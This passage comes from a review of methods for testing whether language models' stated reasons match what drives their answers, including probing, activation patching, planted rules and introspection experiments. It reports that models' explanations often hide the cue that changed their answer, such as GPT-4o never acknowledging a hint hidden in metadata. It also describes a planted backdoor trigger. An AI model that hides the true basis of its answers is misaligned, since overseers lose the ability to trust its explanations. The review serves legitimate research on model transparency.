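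Phi also ignores the direction of a change. Suppose a model cites British spelling as evidence that a certain London columnist wrote a text. If the experimenter Americanises the spelling and the model switches to an American writer, the change is consistent with the stated reason. If the experimenter instead makes the spelling more consistently British and the model stops naming the columnist, the change contradicts the stated reason. Phi counts both cases as matches because the model cited the spelling and changed its answer when the spelling changed.

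## Probing: comparing stated reasons with the model's internal states

Editing a text shows which changes alter a model's answer, but not what the model computed to produce it. If the model's weights are public, researchers can record that computation. A language model splits its input into tokens. For each token, every layer computes an internal state, which is a list of up to several thousand numbers. A token's state can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. The model computes its answer from the last token's state after the final layer, so anything in the text that affects the answer must affect that state.

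### Training a linear probe

Nobody can read a list of several thousand numbers directly, so researchers train a simple classifier, the probe, to do it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's states distinguish AI text from human text. She runs labelled texts through the model and records the state h at the same layer and position each time. She then fits

P(AI | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

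where w contains one weight for each number in h, and w·h is the weighted sum. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. The language model itself doesn't change.

She then tests the probe on texts she left out of training. She has to leave out all versions of a text together, such as a newspaper article and the AI articles based on it. Otherwise the probe could do well by recognising topics.

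A more powerful classifier might score higher, but it might also do work that the model never did. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as on their materials. Their remedy is a control task, in which the labels are made up. For example, "table" might always count as a verb and "run" always as a preposition. The model's states can't contain these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised which word goes with which label. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure as

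selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scores 95% on real parts of speech and 60% on invented ones has a selectivity of 35 points. If it scored 92% on the invented ones, its 95% would be very little evidence that the model's internal states encode parts of speech. In tests on parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

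The control has to account for the shortcut that the probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which states from a model's written reasoning would work when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes did better than this control. In an authorship task, the labels might need to be shuffled among texts of similar length.

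### From present to used

Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present in the model's internal states. After a model reads a newspaper column, a probe could probably detect whether the column is about football, but the model might not use that information when asked who wrote it.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by deleting information. If u is the direction (of length 1) along which a probe reads a property, the simplest deletion is

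h′ = h − (h·u)u,

which leaves the state with no component in that direction. Other directions may contain the same information, so one deletion may not be enough. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from the states of BERT, an early language model, and checked whether its word predictions got worse. How well a probe could read a property was not correlated with how much the property mattered to the predictions.

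Steering means adding a vector to the model's internal state. For example, a researcher might subtract the average state for human texts from the average for AI texts, then add the difference to the state for a new text. If the model uses that difference correctly, it should become more inclined to answer "AI". The baseline is to add random vectors of similar size, since any large enough change to the state can disturb an answer.

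Activation patching copies states from one run into another. If a model attributes a column with spaced dashes to a certain writer, but not a version with the spaces removed, a researcher can copy states from the first run into the second, a few positions at a time, and see which ones bring the writer's name back. Patching can also copy states between two versions of a model, as Laubrock did.

### Good information, poor answers

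A chatbot starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, first by having it imitate example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and then by rewarding preferred or correct answers. Laubrock asked whether post-training changes what a model represents about a text or how it turns that representation into an answer. He used the task of telling AI text from human text because the right answers are known and the texts can be new to the models. People also make this judgement, so he could draw on psychologists' methods for studying it.

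He compared six base models with their post-trained versions. The models came from the Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Apertus series and had 4 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. He asked each model in German whether a person or an AI had written a text, and it had to answer in one word, "Mensch" or "KI".

To measure how well the answers separated the two kinds of text, Laubrock used the probabilities behind the word. Each text's score was log P("KI") − log P("Mensch"), averaged over both orders of the options. Let AUC be the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. Sensitivity is then

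d′ = √2 × z(AUC),

where z converts a probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 is chance. At a d′ of 1 the AI text scores higher in 76% of pairs, and at −1 in only 24%, which means the model tends to find human texts more AI-like.

Sensitivity (d′) is separate from a general preference for one answer. A model can answer "human" every time and still have a positive d′ if its preference for "human" is slightly weaker for AI texts. A negative d′ means this preference is stronger for AI texts, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model gave many wrong answers. The distinction matters here because in 23 of 36 conditions a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

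The probes had no trouble with any of the three sets of German texts.

| Texts | Human | AI | Source of the AI texts | Median d′ of probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages, cut to 25 words | 61 | 239 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 1.35 |
| Newspaper segments, from 14 articles | 38 | 65 | GPT-5.4 | 2.66 |
| Textbook chapter summaries | 119 | 119 | ChatGPT 5.3 | 3.70 |

These values correspond to ordering about 83%, 97% and more than 99% of pairs correctly. When Laubrock shuffled the labels, the probes did no better than chance, so their success didn't come from a leak between training and test texts.

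But simple classifiers that only counted words did as well as the probes or better, with a d′ of 1.73 on the chats. The probes may therefore have detected only a text's vocabulary, preserved in the models' internal states, and not anything like a concept of AI authorship.

The models' own answers were far worse. The table shows their d′ before and after post-training, with the same plain prompt.

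| Model | Chats | Newspaper | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

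The average change is −0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.56 to −0.11. A model that started at chance and changed by this much would give the AI text the higher score in about 40% of pairs. All six models got worse on average, though OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 did so only slightly. Most of the drop came during supervised fine-tuning in the models whose developers had released intermediate versions.

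The individual figures are less reliable than the average. Laubrock repeated the comparison with two other prompts, and the average change across all three prompts was −0.29. Only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type got worse with every prompt.

#### Why the order was reversed

On the chats, most post-trained models seemed to have the signs of AI writing backwards. Laubrock measured 34 properties of each message and found that these models leaned towards "AI" when a message had long words, many nouns and adjectives, and low readability. But the human messages had more long words and adjectives, while the AI messages had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary. He suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI prose as formal and elaborate, but he couldn't test this. The findings are also only correlations, and many of the 34 properties tend to occur together.

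The signs of AI writing also differ between kinds of text. A probe trained on the newspaper segments ranked the chats in the wrong order when Laubrock applied it to them without retraining it. A model that judges every text by the same signs can therefore do well on news and worse than chance on chats.

Giving the models 16 labelled examples improved their answers in most conditions, so part of the problem was a mistaken idea of what AI text looks like. But in all five comparisons, the post-trained model was still less sensitive than its base model.

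The answers also depended on information outside the text. In one experiment, the prompt stated what share of the texts an AI had written. Raising this share from 20% to 80% should shift the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, if the model combines it correctly with its other evidence. The base models shifted by 0.06 to 0.51 times that amount, and five of the six post-trained models by 1.3 to 3.9 times. If one of those five explained its answer only by the text's style, it would leave out a major influence on the answer.

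#### Where the change happened

To find out which layers were responsible, Laubrock used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another. The upper layers did not determine how well the combined model did, so fine-tuning had changed more than the last steps before the answer. On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43 and the fine-tuned version had −0.04. A model with the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned version had a d′ of 0.59, and the reverse combination had −0.50.

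Both results lie outside the range of the two original models, so stitching has effects of its own. The experiment shows that early layers can carry the difference into another version of the model, but not that they compute it.

Patching by position gave a clearer picture. Laubrock exchanged states between the two Apertus versions halfway through the network, at layer 16.

| States exchanged | d′ of fine-tuned model with base states | d′ of base model with fine-tuned states |
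|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | 0.43 |
| At the text | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| After the text | 0.41 | −0.42 |

Swapping the states at the text made almost no difference, but swapping the states at the question that follows transferred the whole change or more. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

The states at the text may still have mattered. By layer 16 the later positions have already drawn on the text, so replacing the text states there wouldn't remove the information those positions already hold. When Laubrock patched lower layers, the text states carried part of the change in Apertus (22–64%, depending on the layer and direction), but none of it in OLMo 2.

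Steering added little. In 6 of 17 tests, pushing a model's internal state towards "AI" changed the answer more than random pushes did, and in all six it made the model favour "human". Laubrock treats this as a consistency check rather than proof that the models read the information backwards, because the push was the average difference between AI and human texts at the position that produces the answer. If human texts already lean more towards "AI" there, the push will nearly always reproduce that pattern.

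#### Negated statements

Post-training had the opposite effect when the models judged whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes on the base models separated true from false perfectly (a d′ of 4.54, the highest possible with 748 pairs), but the Apertus base model's answers had a d′ of −0.88. After fine-tuning, its answers were perfect too, and the d′ of OLMo 2's answers rose from 0.80 to 3.36.

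Laubrock trained a probe on plain statements about which country a city is in, then applied it to negated ones. It labelled the true ones false and the false ones true, as it would if it detected only whether the city and the country belong together. The base models therefore seem not to have processed the word "not".

This repair occurred at different positions in the two models. In OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned model's layer 12 states at the statement into the base model transferred 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning can also change how a model represents its input. In Apertus, copying the states at the statement never transferred more than 23%, and most of the improvement came from the positions after it.

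Training data may explain why one judgement improved and the other got worse. Among the 939,344 conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2, Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, and none to judge whether a text was by a person or an AI. His search could have missed some requests, and it can't show which examples affected the model's judgements.

#### Two thousand labelled judgements

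Laubrock then tested the role of training data directly. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and, in most conditions, 1,994 judgements of German news articles. Only these judgements differed between conditions. The table shows the d′ of the answers after fine-tuning.

| Added judgements | New news articles | Newspaper | Textbooks | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
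| Human or AI, correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Human or AI, formal texts labelled "AI" | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Human or AI, random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| A question about the article's topic | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Correct labels greatly improved the answers on the newspaper and textbook texts but lowered accuracy on the chats to below chance. Probes could still detect who wrote the chats about as well as before, so the model's internal states still contained that information.

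The model probably learned to judge every text by the signs of AI news. Laubrock tested this by training a probe for AI news on the base model and applying it to each chat message. The probe's scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and at 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Classifiers that only counted words or letter sequences in the same news reached correlations of 0.32 and 0.43. The answers thus seem to follow something the base model already represented, which is better evidence that the model uses that representation than a successful probe alone.

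It is still unclear whether the original post-training caused the decline in the same way. Training on the 20,000 ordinary conversations alone didn't reproduce it, but they were only about 2% of the original data.

#### Why frontier models do better

These results are compatible with the 94–95% accuracy that Desai and colleagues report for the best models of late 2026, because the studies differ in almost every respect. Laubrock's models were much smaller, read German texts (some only 25 words long) and had to answer immediately in one word. Desai's frontier models were several generations newer, mostly read longer texts and listed evidence before they answered. Text length can't fully explain the gap in accuracy, since Qwen3 did worst on the newspaper segments, which are longer than the chats.

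The four commercial models in the pilot study rarely answered "AI", but their confidence ratings suggest that capability matters. For GPT-5.4-mini, the smallest model, the AUC of these ratings was 0.20–0.34 depending on the prompt, which means it tended to rank the messages in the wrong order. For Claude Opus 4.6, the AUC was 0.69–0.90, so Opus could evidently tell the messages apart to some extent and was mainly too reluctant to answer "AI".

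The study found a gap between what models represent and what they answer, but it didn't test any rationales, because none of the models in the main experiments gave reasons. It still shows how a careless test of rationales could go wrong. Suppose one of these models had cited a message's varied vocabulary as a sign of AI writing. The cue is valid, and a probe could probably find it in the model's states, so the rationale would seem to be confirmed even if the answer had depended on long words instead.

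### Testing a cited cue inside the model

To test a rationale, an experimenter therefore has to find the cited cue in the model's internal states and then change it there. If a model names a columnist and cites her spaced dashes as the reason, the experimenter could proceed as follows.

1. Train a probe to tell texts with spaced dashes from copies with the spaces removed, and check it on new texts and against a control task.
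2. Run the model on the column and delete what the probe reads, or patch in states from the copy without spaces.
3. Compare how often the verdict changes with how often it changes after deletions of similar size in random directions.
4. Do the same for cues that the rationale doesn't cite, to look for omissions.

Changing the model's internal state avoids giving it a strange-looking text, but the direction that the probe found may also carry other information, such as whether the text is British. Laubrock also cites earlier work showing that such a change can affect the output through a different mechanism from the one the researcher intended. The result would be more convincing if an ordinary edit of the text had the same effect.

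Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroFaith*, have built a general version of this test. Another language model extracts the concepts c₁ to c_p that an explanation cites, and an interpretability method gives each one a score I(c) for its role in the model's states. The explanation's faithfulness is the share of cited concepts with a positive score:

F = (1/p) × (number of cited concepts with I(c) > 0).

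The meaning of F depends on how the researchers compute I(c). I(c) can measure whether a concept is detectable in the model's internal states, or whether changing the states that represent it affects the answer. Only the second measure tests whether the model uses the concept to produce its answer.

Bhan and colleagues tested models' explanations of their answers to two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. If a model answers Sweden and explains that the director is Ingmar Bergman, the explanation passes if "Ingmar Bergman" can be decoded from the model's internal states while it reads the question. For correct answers, 48–69% of explanations passed, depending on the model. A pass is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because a model could represent Bergman but still answer from a memorised association between *Persona* and Sweden.

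F also doesn't measure omissions, so an explanation that cites one minor cue and leaves out the main one gets a perfect score. This is why the fourth step above matters. Bhan and colleagues tested two-step questions and text classification, but not source attribution.

An earlier proposal, *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), used activation patching to measure the faithfulness of explanations. It acknowledges that nobody can establish complete faithfulness without reverse-engineering billions of parameters. Bhan and colleagues object that such methods compare which parts of a model produce the answer and the explanation, but not what those parts represent. These tests are easier to check on models trained to have known preferences.

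### When the rationale's own states contain the answer

Developers might hope to make a model's rationales more faithful by training the internal states behind them to contain the right information. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) tried this with small models that wrote an explanation followed by a short claim that a computer could check. Training rewarded the model when a linear classifier could predict the correct claim from the model's average internal state over the explanation.

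On explanations of computer code, the classifier reached 98.6% accuracy, but the explanations were wrong. For selection sort, one model correctly tagged the running time as O(n²), which grows with the square of the list's length, but its prose described a program that adds up a list in a single pass, with a running time of O(n). In a follow-up with GPT-2, the prose gave the right running time in about 18% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing among the three options.

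Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained the models on explanations that didn't match the code, which makes the wrong prose less surprising. It is more interesting that putting 10,000 times as much weight on the classifier's accuracy made no difference to the prose. The classifier learned its task almost at once, and nothing in the training rewarded the model for writing what the classifier could detect. They use "unfaithful" to mean that the prose and the tags describe different programs, and didn't test whether the prose described how the model had chosen its tags.

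They did test whether the model uses the explanation's states to make its claim, but in a simpler, artificial task. Patching those states at the first layer changed the claim in 73–89% of cases in models trained with the classifier, compared with 31% in a model trained without it. In a harder version of the task, the model trained without the classifier made the right claim every time, but the classifier could read that claim from the explanation's states only 5% of the time, so the model had evidently learned to get the claim from somewhere else.

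### Directing attention to what mattered

In *Faithfulness Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) intervene while the model is writing its explanation. They first gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and asked the model to explain its answer in the cases where it switched to the hinted one. According to an AI judge, GPT-4o acknowledged the hint in none of 50 cases where it was hidden in the question's metadata. Llama 3.1 8B acknowledged a professor's hint 21% of the time and a taxi driver's hint only 2% of the time.

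To improve this, they estimated how much each token in the question had contributed to the answer. As the model wrote its explanation, they increased its attention to those tokens in three middle layers:

new attention to token i = old attention + α × relevance of token i.

An α that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large makes the text repetitive. At the chosen setting, Llama's rate of acknowledging the hint rose from 3–36% to 10–48%, depending on the type of hint.

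This suggests that some explanations omit a cue because the model pays too little attention to it while explaining itself. But the test included only cases where the hint had changed the answer, so the results don't show how often the method makes a model cite a hint it had ignored. In an authorship task, the highlighted tokens might be hundreds of common words such as "which", and drawing the model's attention to them wouldn't necessarily help it explain what they have in common.

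### Putting internal states into words

Researchers at Anthropic have developed the natural language autoencoder, which describes a state in plain English without a probe. It consists of two adapted copies of the model. One turns a state h into a short description, and the other reconstructs the state as ĥ from that description alone. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructions capture roughly 60–80% of the variation among states.

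Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this reconstruction test checks whether a description identifies a state, not whether it correctly explains what the state does. They imagine a description that makes two claims: that the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the first claim to reconstruct the state. If so, the other claim could be false without making the reconstruction any worse.

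In an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model seemed to represent "Texas" before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, it answered "Sacramento". This tested the explanation that the model used its representation of the state to find the capital, and a different result could have shown that explanation to be wrong.

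Anthropic's own results partly support the criticism. When the researchers deleted individual claims about the input from the descriptions, the reconstruction suffered most from losing true claims. But it suffered more from losing false claims that were close to the truth than from losing unrelated ones, so a false claim can help the reconstruction if it is nearly right. The descriptions also didn't contain fewer invented details as training went on.

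However, the argument doesn't show that the descriptions are usually wrong, and the Anthropic researchers don't rely on reconstruction alone. In one test, a description indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", converted the original and edited descriptions into internal states, and steered the model with the difference between the two states. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this as evidence, but point out that it comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. The Anthropic researchers recommend looking for recurring themes in the descriptions and checking them by other methods.

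Šekrst and Geld are most concerned about cases with no independent check, such as whether a model believes it is being tested. Authorship is easier to check. If a description indicates that the model recognised Joyce Carol Oates by her sentence fragments, an experimenter can rewrite the fragments as full sentences, run the model again and see whether it still names her.

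## Planted rules: models whose deciding features are known in advance

With edits and probes, the experimenter has to work out what the model based its verdict on before grading the rationale, and may get this wrong. Planting a rule removes much of that guesswork. The experimenter picks a rule, such as "answer True if the text contains the word 'lizard'", trains a model on examples labelled by that rule without ever stating it, and then asks the model how it decides. If the model has learned the rule, a rationale that cites the text's length is wrong.

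The catch is in the "if". A model can give all the right answers and still not be using the rule.

### Full marks from half the features

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on pictures designed so that the relevant features were objects in the centre and objects at the edge. It labelled every training picture correctly, but they found through testing that it relied only on the objects at the edge. Anyone who assumed that it used both would have wrongly marked down an explanation that pointed only to the edge.

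Training rewards correct answers however the model reaches them. If part of the intended evidence is enough to get the labels right, a model may learn to use only that part. Zhang and colleagues call this the Rashomon effect, a term from statistics for equally accurate models that use different information.

Their remedy was to set the network's weights by hand. Their main network finds the most common foreground colour in an image by counting pixels. For each colour, it computes

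C(r, g, b) = ReLU( I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2 ),

where each I is 1 if the pixel's red, green or blue value matches the target and 0 otherwise, and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. Three matches give 1, and two or fewer give 0. Later layers add up the results, so every foreground pixel matters, and they all matter equally.

Nobody can write a language model's weights by hand, so the experimenter has to train the rule in or put it in the prompt, and then check what the model does with it. In one such check, from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), the prompt tells a model to classify a medical note as urgent if it mentions a certain code word, whatever the symptoms. Models with at least three billion parameters followed rules of this kind 85–96% of the time overall. They handled decoy words and near-synonyms well, but were right only 28–31% of the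 time when the code word was inside a longer word, as "velvet" is in "velvetwood". They seem to have responded to the sequence of letters even when it wasn't a separate word. A rationale that cited the code word would therefore be true of most notes but would slightly misdescribe the rule the model was apparently following.

In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor, a small mark that makes a model give a chosen answer whenever the mark appears in the input. They assumed only that the model would learn at least part of the mark. They saved copies of the model during training and checked whether an explanation method highlighted the mark more as the model came to respond to it. In one example, the correlation between the highlighting and the model's response was 0.979 for one method and 0.607 for another. These methods highlight parts of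 an input rather than stating reasons in words.

### ArticulateRules: can a model state a one-line rule?

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduced the first large test of stated rules, a dataset called ArticulateRules built from 29 types of rule. Each input is a string of five words or digits, such as "song rome rain snow paris", labeled True or False. The rules include "starts with the word 'lizard'", "contains a digit" and "does not contain the word 'pig'".

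Ordinary examples don't show exactly which rule a model is following. If every True string contains "dog", the rule might or might not also cover "DOG". Sherburn and colleagues therefore altered strings in 15 ways, for example by changing the case, misspelling the key word ("recieve"), translating it ("gato" for "cat") or splitting it with a space. A model that handles these strings correctly is probably following something close to the intended rule. But if that rule is "contains 'lizard'", the model could still be following "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that never appears in the tests. The researchers acknowledge this and accept a rule that predicts the model's answers on a wide range of inputs. If a model stated a different rule that fitted its own answers equally well, they counted the stated rule as correct.

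The first experiment used a prompt containing 64 labelled strings, half of them altered, with no training. The model either labelled a new string or stated the rule. The table gives each model's average accuracy on the three rules it classified best.

| Model | Labels ordinary strings | Labels altered strings | Picks the rule from two options | States the rule in its own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
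| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| Curie (a smaller GPT-3) | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |

GPT-3 labelled the strings nearly as well as GPT-4 but almost never produced a correct description of the rule. Even when given two possible rules to choose from, it did no better than chance.

Sherburn and colleagues then trained GPT-3 to follow the rules more reliably. They kept the ten rules for which it reached 100% accuracy on ordinary strings, and trained it further on altered strings until it exceeded 90% on both kinds for all ten. When they asked this model to state the rules, it got none right. They next trained it on correct statements of nine of the rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule. It still scored 0% on seven of the ten, and more than 15% on only one.

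The rules the model had learned weren't fully robust. When the researchers left one kind of alteration (added text formatting) out of training, the model scored above 90% on strings with that alteration for only three of the ten rules. But this can't explain why it failed to describe what it did with ordinary strings.

It's less clear that GPT-3 failed because it lacked self-knowledge. The prompts for the trained model still contained 32 labelled strings, and people needed only 16 to work out even the hardest rule, so anyone reading the prompt could have given the right answer without knowing anything about GPT-3. The model may have been bad at putting a pattern into words. GPT-4's 72% may not show self-knowledge either, because the model could have worked out the rule from the examples without consulting whatever it used to label them. Sherburn and colleagues accept that their method can't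 distinguish self-knowledge from the ability to find and state a rule from examples, and they describe success on it as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

Most of this work was finished by June 2023. Nobody seems to have published a rerun on current models, and a rerun would be a poor test if those models can solve such puzzles by inspection. Later studies of newer models plant rules that can't be worked out from the prompt.

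### Macbeth buys a condo

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted sets of preferences in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 choosers with familiar names, each of whom always makes one kind of choice. Macbeth chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differ in five attributes, and each chooser has a random weight ωᵢ between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The chooser takes the option with the higher score,

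score = Σ ωᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, rescaled so that different units are comparable.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for floor area and 100 for ceiling height, and two condos are otherwise equal. Condo A has rescaled values of 0.9 for area and 0.5 for ceiling height, and condo B has 0.3 and 0.2. A scores −54 + 50 = −4 and B scores −18 + 20 = 2, so Macbeth chooses B, even though he likes high ceilings and A's are higher. A model that learns to choose like this has to weigh the attributes against each other. That resembles judging authorship more than looking for "lizard" does.

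Plunkett and colleagues showed the models 50 choices by each character, but never the weights, and then had them make 50 new choices per character. They fitted a logistic regression to the new choices to recover the weights the models were using. The regression has the same form as a linear probe, but its inputs are the differences between the two options. The recovered weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences well but not perfectly.

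This step deals with much of the problem that AttributionLab exposed. The researchers compared the models' self-reports with the recovered weights, not the planted ones, so a model that had learned a slightly wrong rule and described it accurately would get a good score.

To get the self-reports, the researchers asked the models to imagine making a decision as Macbeth and to report only how heavily they weighted each attribute. They asked in new conversations, so the models couldn't look back at any choices they had made. The table shows how well the reports correlated with the weights recovered from the models' choices.

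| Preferences | Stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Reports by the original model, before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted | After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted | After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own | Before training on correct reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | After training on correct reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

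The first row rules out common sense as an explanation. The original models would presumably predict that Macbeth wants a big, bright condo, but Macbeth's weights are random, so he is just as likely to want a small, dark one. For the third row, the researchers trained each model on correct reports for half of the characters and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves.

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.75 means about 56%. The highest correlation researchers have found for people describing their own choices is about 0.80. Some of the shortfall may come from estimating the weights from 50 choices, which introduces error and lowers the correlation even for a perfect report.

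#### Preferences nobody planted

The last two rows of the table matter most for authorship, because nobody planted those preferences. The models chose on behalf of 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, using the associations they already had with each character. Training the models on reports of planted weights also made their reports of these unplanted weights more accurate.

The initial correlations of 0.46 and 0.40 are weak evidence of self-knowledge. Anyone who knows *Les Misérables* might guess that Jean Valjean would want a cheap cereal, and a model could use that guess both to choose a cereal and to describe its choice. The increase to about 0.70 is harder to explain this way, since a model can't learn anything about cereal from random weights for Macbeth's condos.

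Part of the increase may come from the model learning how to use the answer scale. A weight of −80 for noise means a strong dislike of noise, but a model asked how heavily it weighted noise could easily answer 80. Training on correct reports would fix that confusion for every character without giving the model better access to its preferences.

### Right for a separate reason

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspect. Training on the choices could have separately taught a model to choose like Macbeth and to describe Macbeth's tastes. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, use the term causal bypassing for cases like this, where a report is accurate but doesn't depend on the state it describes. Similarly, someone from a thrifty family may learn both to buy the cheapest brand and to say "I'm careful with money",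 and may go on saying it after they start buying expensive brands.

A bypassed report can still be faithful, but we would have no reason to trust it once the basis changed or in cases the training didn't cover.

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for bypassing by changing the signal the model had to report. They used simple signals, such as the activation of one neuron (a single number inside the network), because they could overwrite these exactly. They compared the model's report with the true value in two situations.

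| Reports of natural values | Reports of overwritten values | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The report depends on the signal |
| Accurate | Inaccurate | The model predicts the signal from something else |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The model only detects that someone has tampered with it |

After ordinary training, most models fell in the second row. They reported natural values well, but for neurons in later layers their reports were usually unrelated to the overwritten value. They had evidently learned to predict the neuron's normal value from the text. For some early-layer neurons close to the question, the reports did follow the new value, with correlations of up to 0.86.

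Tang and colleagues then included overwritten values in the training, which minimised

w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on overwritten values),

plus a term that kept the model's ordinary text predictions close to the original ones. The reports now followed the overwritten values much better. They also became more accurate on natural values, mainly for text unlike the training data, such as Bengali. The ability carried over to other positions in a text, but not to neurons or layers that the training had left out.

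The main experiments used models with one or two billion parameters, and a neuron's activation is not a reason. The test would be much harder to apply to the reasons in an authorship rationale, because a researcher can set a neuron's activation to 3.7 but can't set as precisely how much weight a model gives to sentence fragments.

### The same model before and after it can explain itself

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the random-weights experiment on open models so that they could examine what changed inside the models. They trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The experiment again used 100 characters with five weights each, including Gregor Samsa, who buys washing machines.

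Three sets of weights are involved: the planted ones p, the ones recovered from the model's choices p̂, and the ones the model reports p̃. Atkinson and colleagues measured

decision performance = corr(p̂, p)

faithfulness = corr(p̂, p̃).

The researchers never trained the model to report its weights. Between 1,000 and 3,000 training steps, Qwen3-32B's decision performance rose from 0.82 to 0.92, while its faithfulness rose from 0.25 to 0.83. The model had mostly learned to choose correctly by the first checkpoint, but could describe its choices only by the second. If the researchers had stopped at 1,000 steps, they might have concluded that the model lacked this kind of self-knowledge.

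How well a model follows a planted rule is a poor guide to how well it can state the rule. All the Qwen3 models that Atkinson and colleagues tried, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, reached a decision performance of about 0.9, but only the largest began to report the planted weights accurately. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their choices, which is worse than random reports would do, and Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain why. In Gemma-4 31B, some training runs produced accurate reports and others didn't, even when decision performance was high, and there was no delay like the one in Qwen3.

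The low score at the first checkpoint also depended on asking the model to give its weights straight away. In a single run where the researchers let it reason first, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. It may have tried out a few imaginary choices and inferred its weights from them, as an outsider would.

#### Where the model keeps its preferences

To find what had changed between the two checkpoints, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from one layer after another and noted when the choices and reports broke down. In the later checkpoint, they broke down five or six layers earlier, out of 64 layers. The information about preferences had apparently moved to earlier layers.

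They suggest that a model already has machinery for putting things into words, and that this machinery can use a preference only if it is stored in an early enough layer. Each layer passes its results only to later layers, so a preference that first appears near the end of the network may be able to influence a choice but appear too late to influence a description.

An experiment on Qwen3-14B supports this. The model couldn't report its preferences accurately with adapters on all 40 layers, but its reports were much better with adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20. The smaller number of trainable weights doesn't explain the improvement, because adapters on only the later layers gave a faithfulness of zero or below.

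#### Do choosing and explaining use the same parts?

If a report depends on the preferences that drive the choices, reporting and choosing should use some of the same components. Atkinson and colleagues tested this on 32 pairs of small new adapters. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one was added to the 1,000-step model and the other to the 3,000-step model. All 64 adapters made good choices. The researchers kept only pairs in which the first adapter's faithfulness was below 0.3 and the second's was above 0.9.

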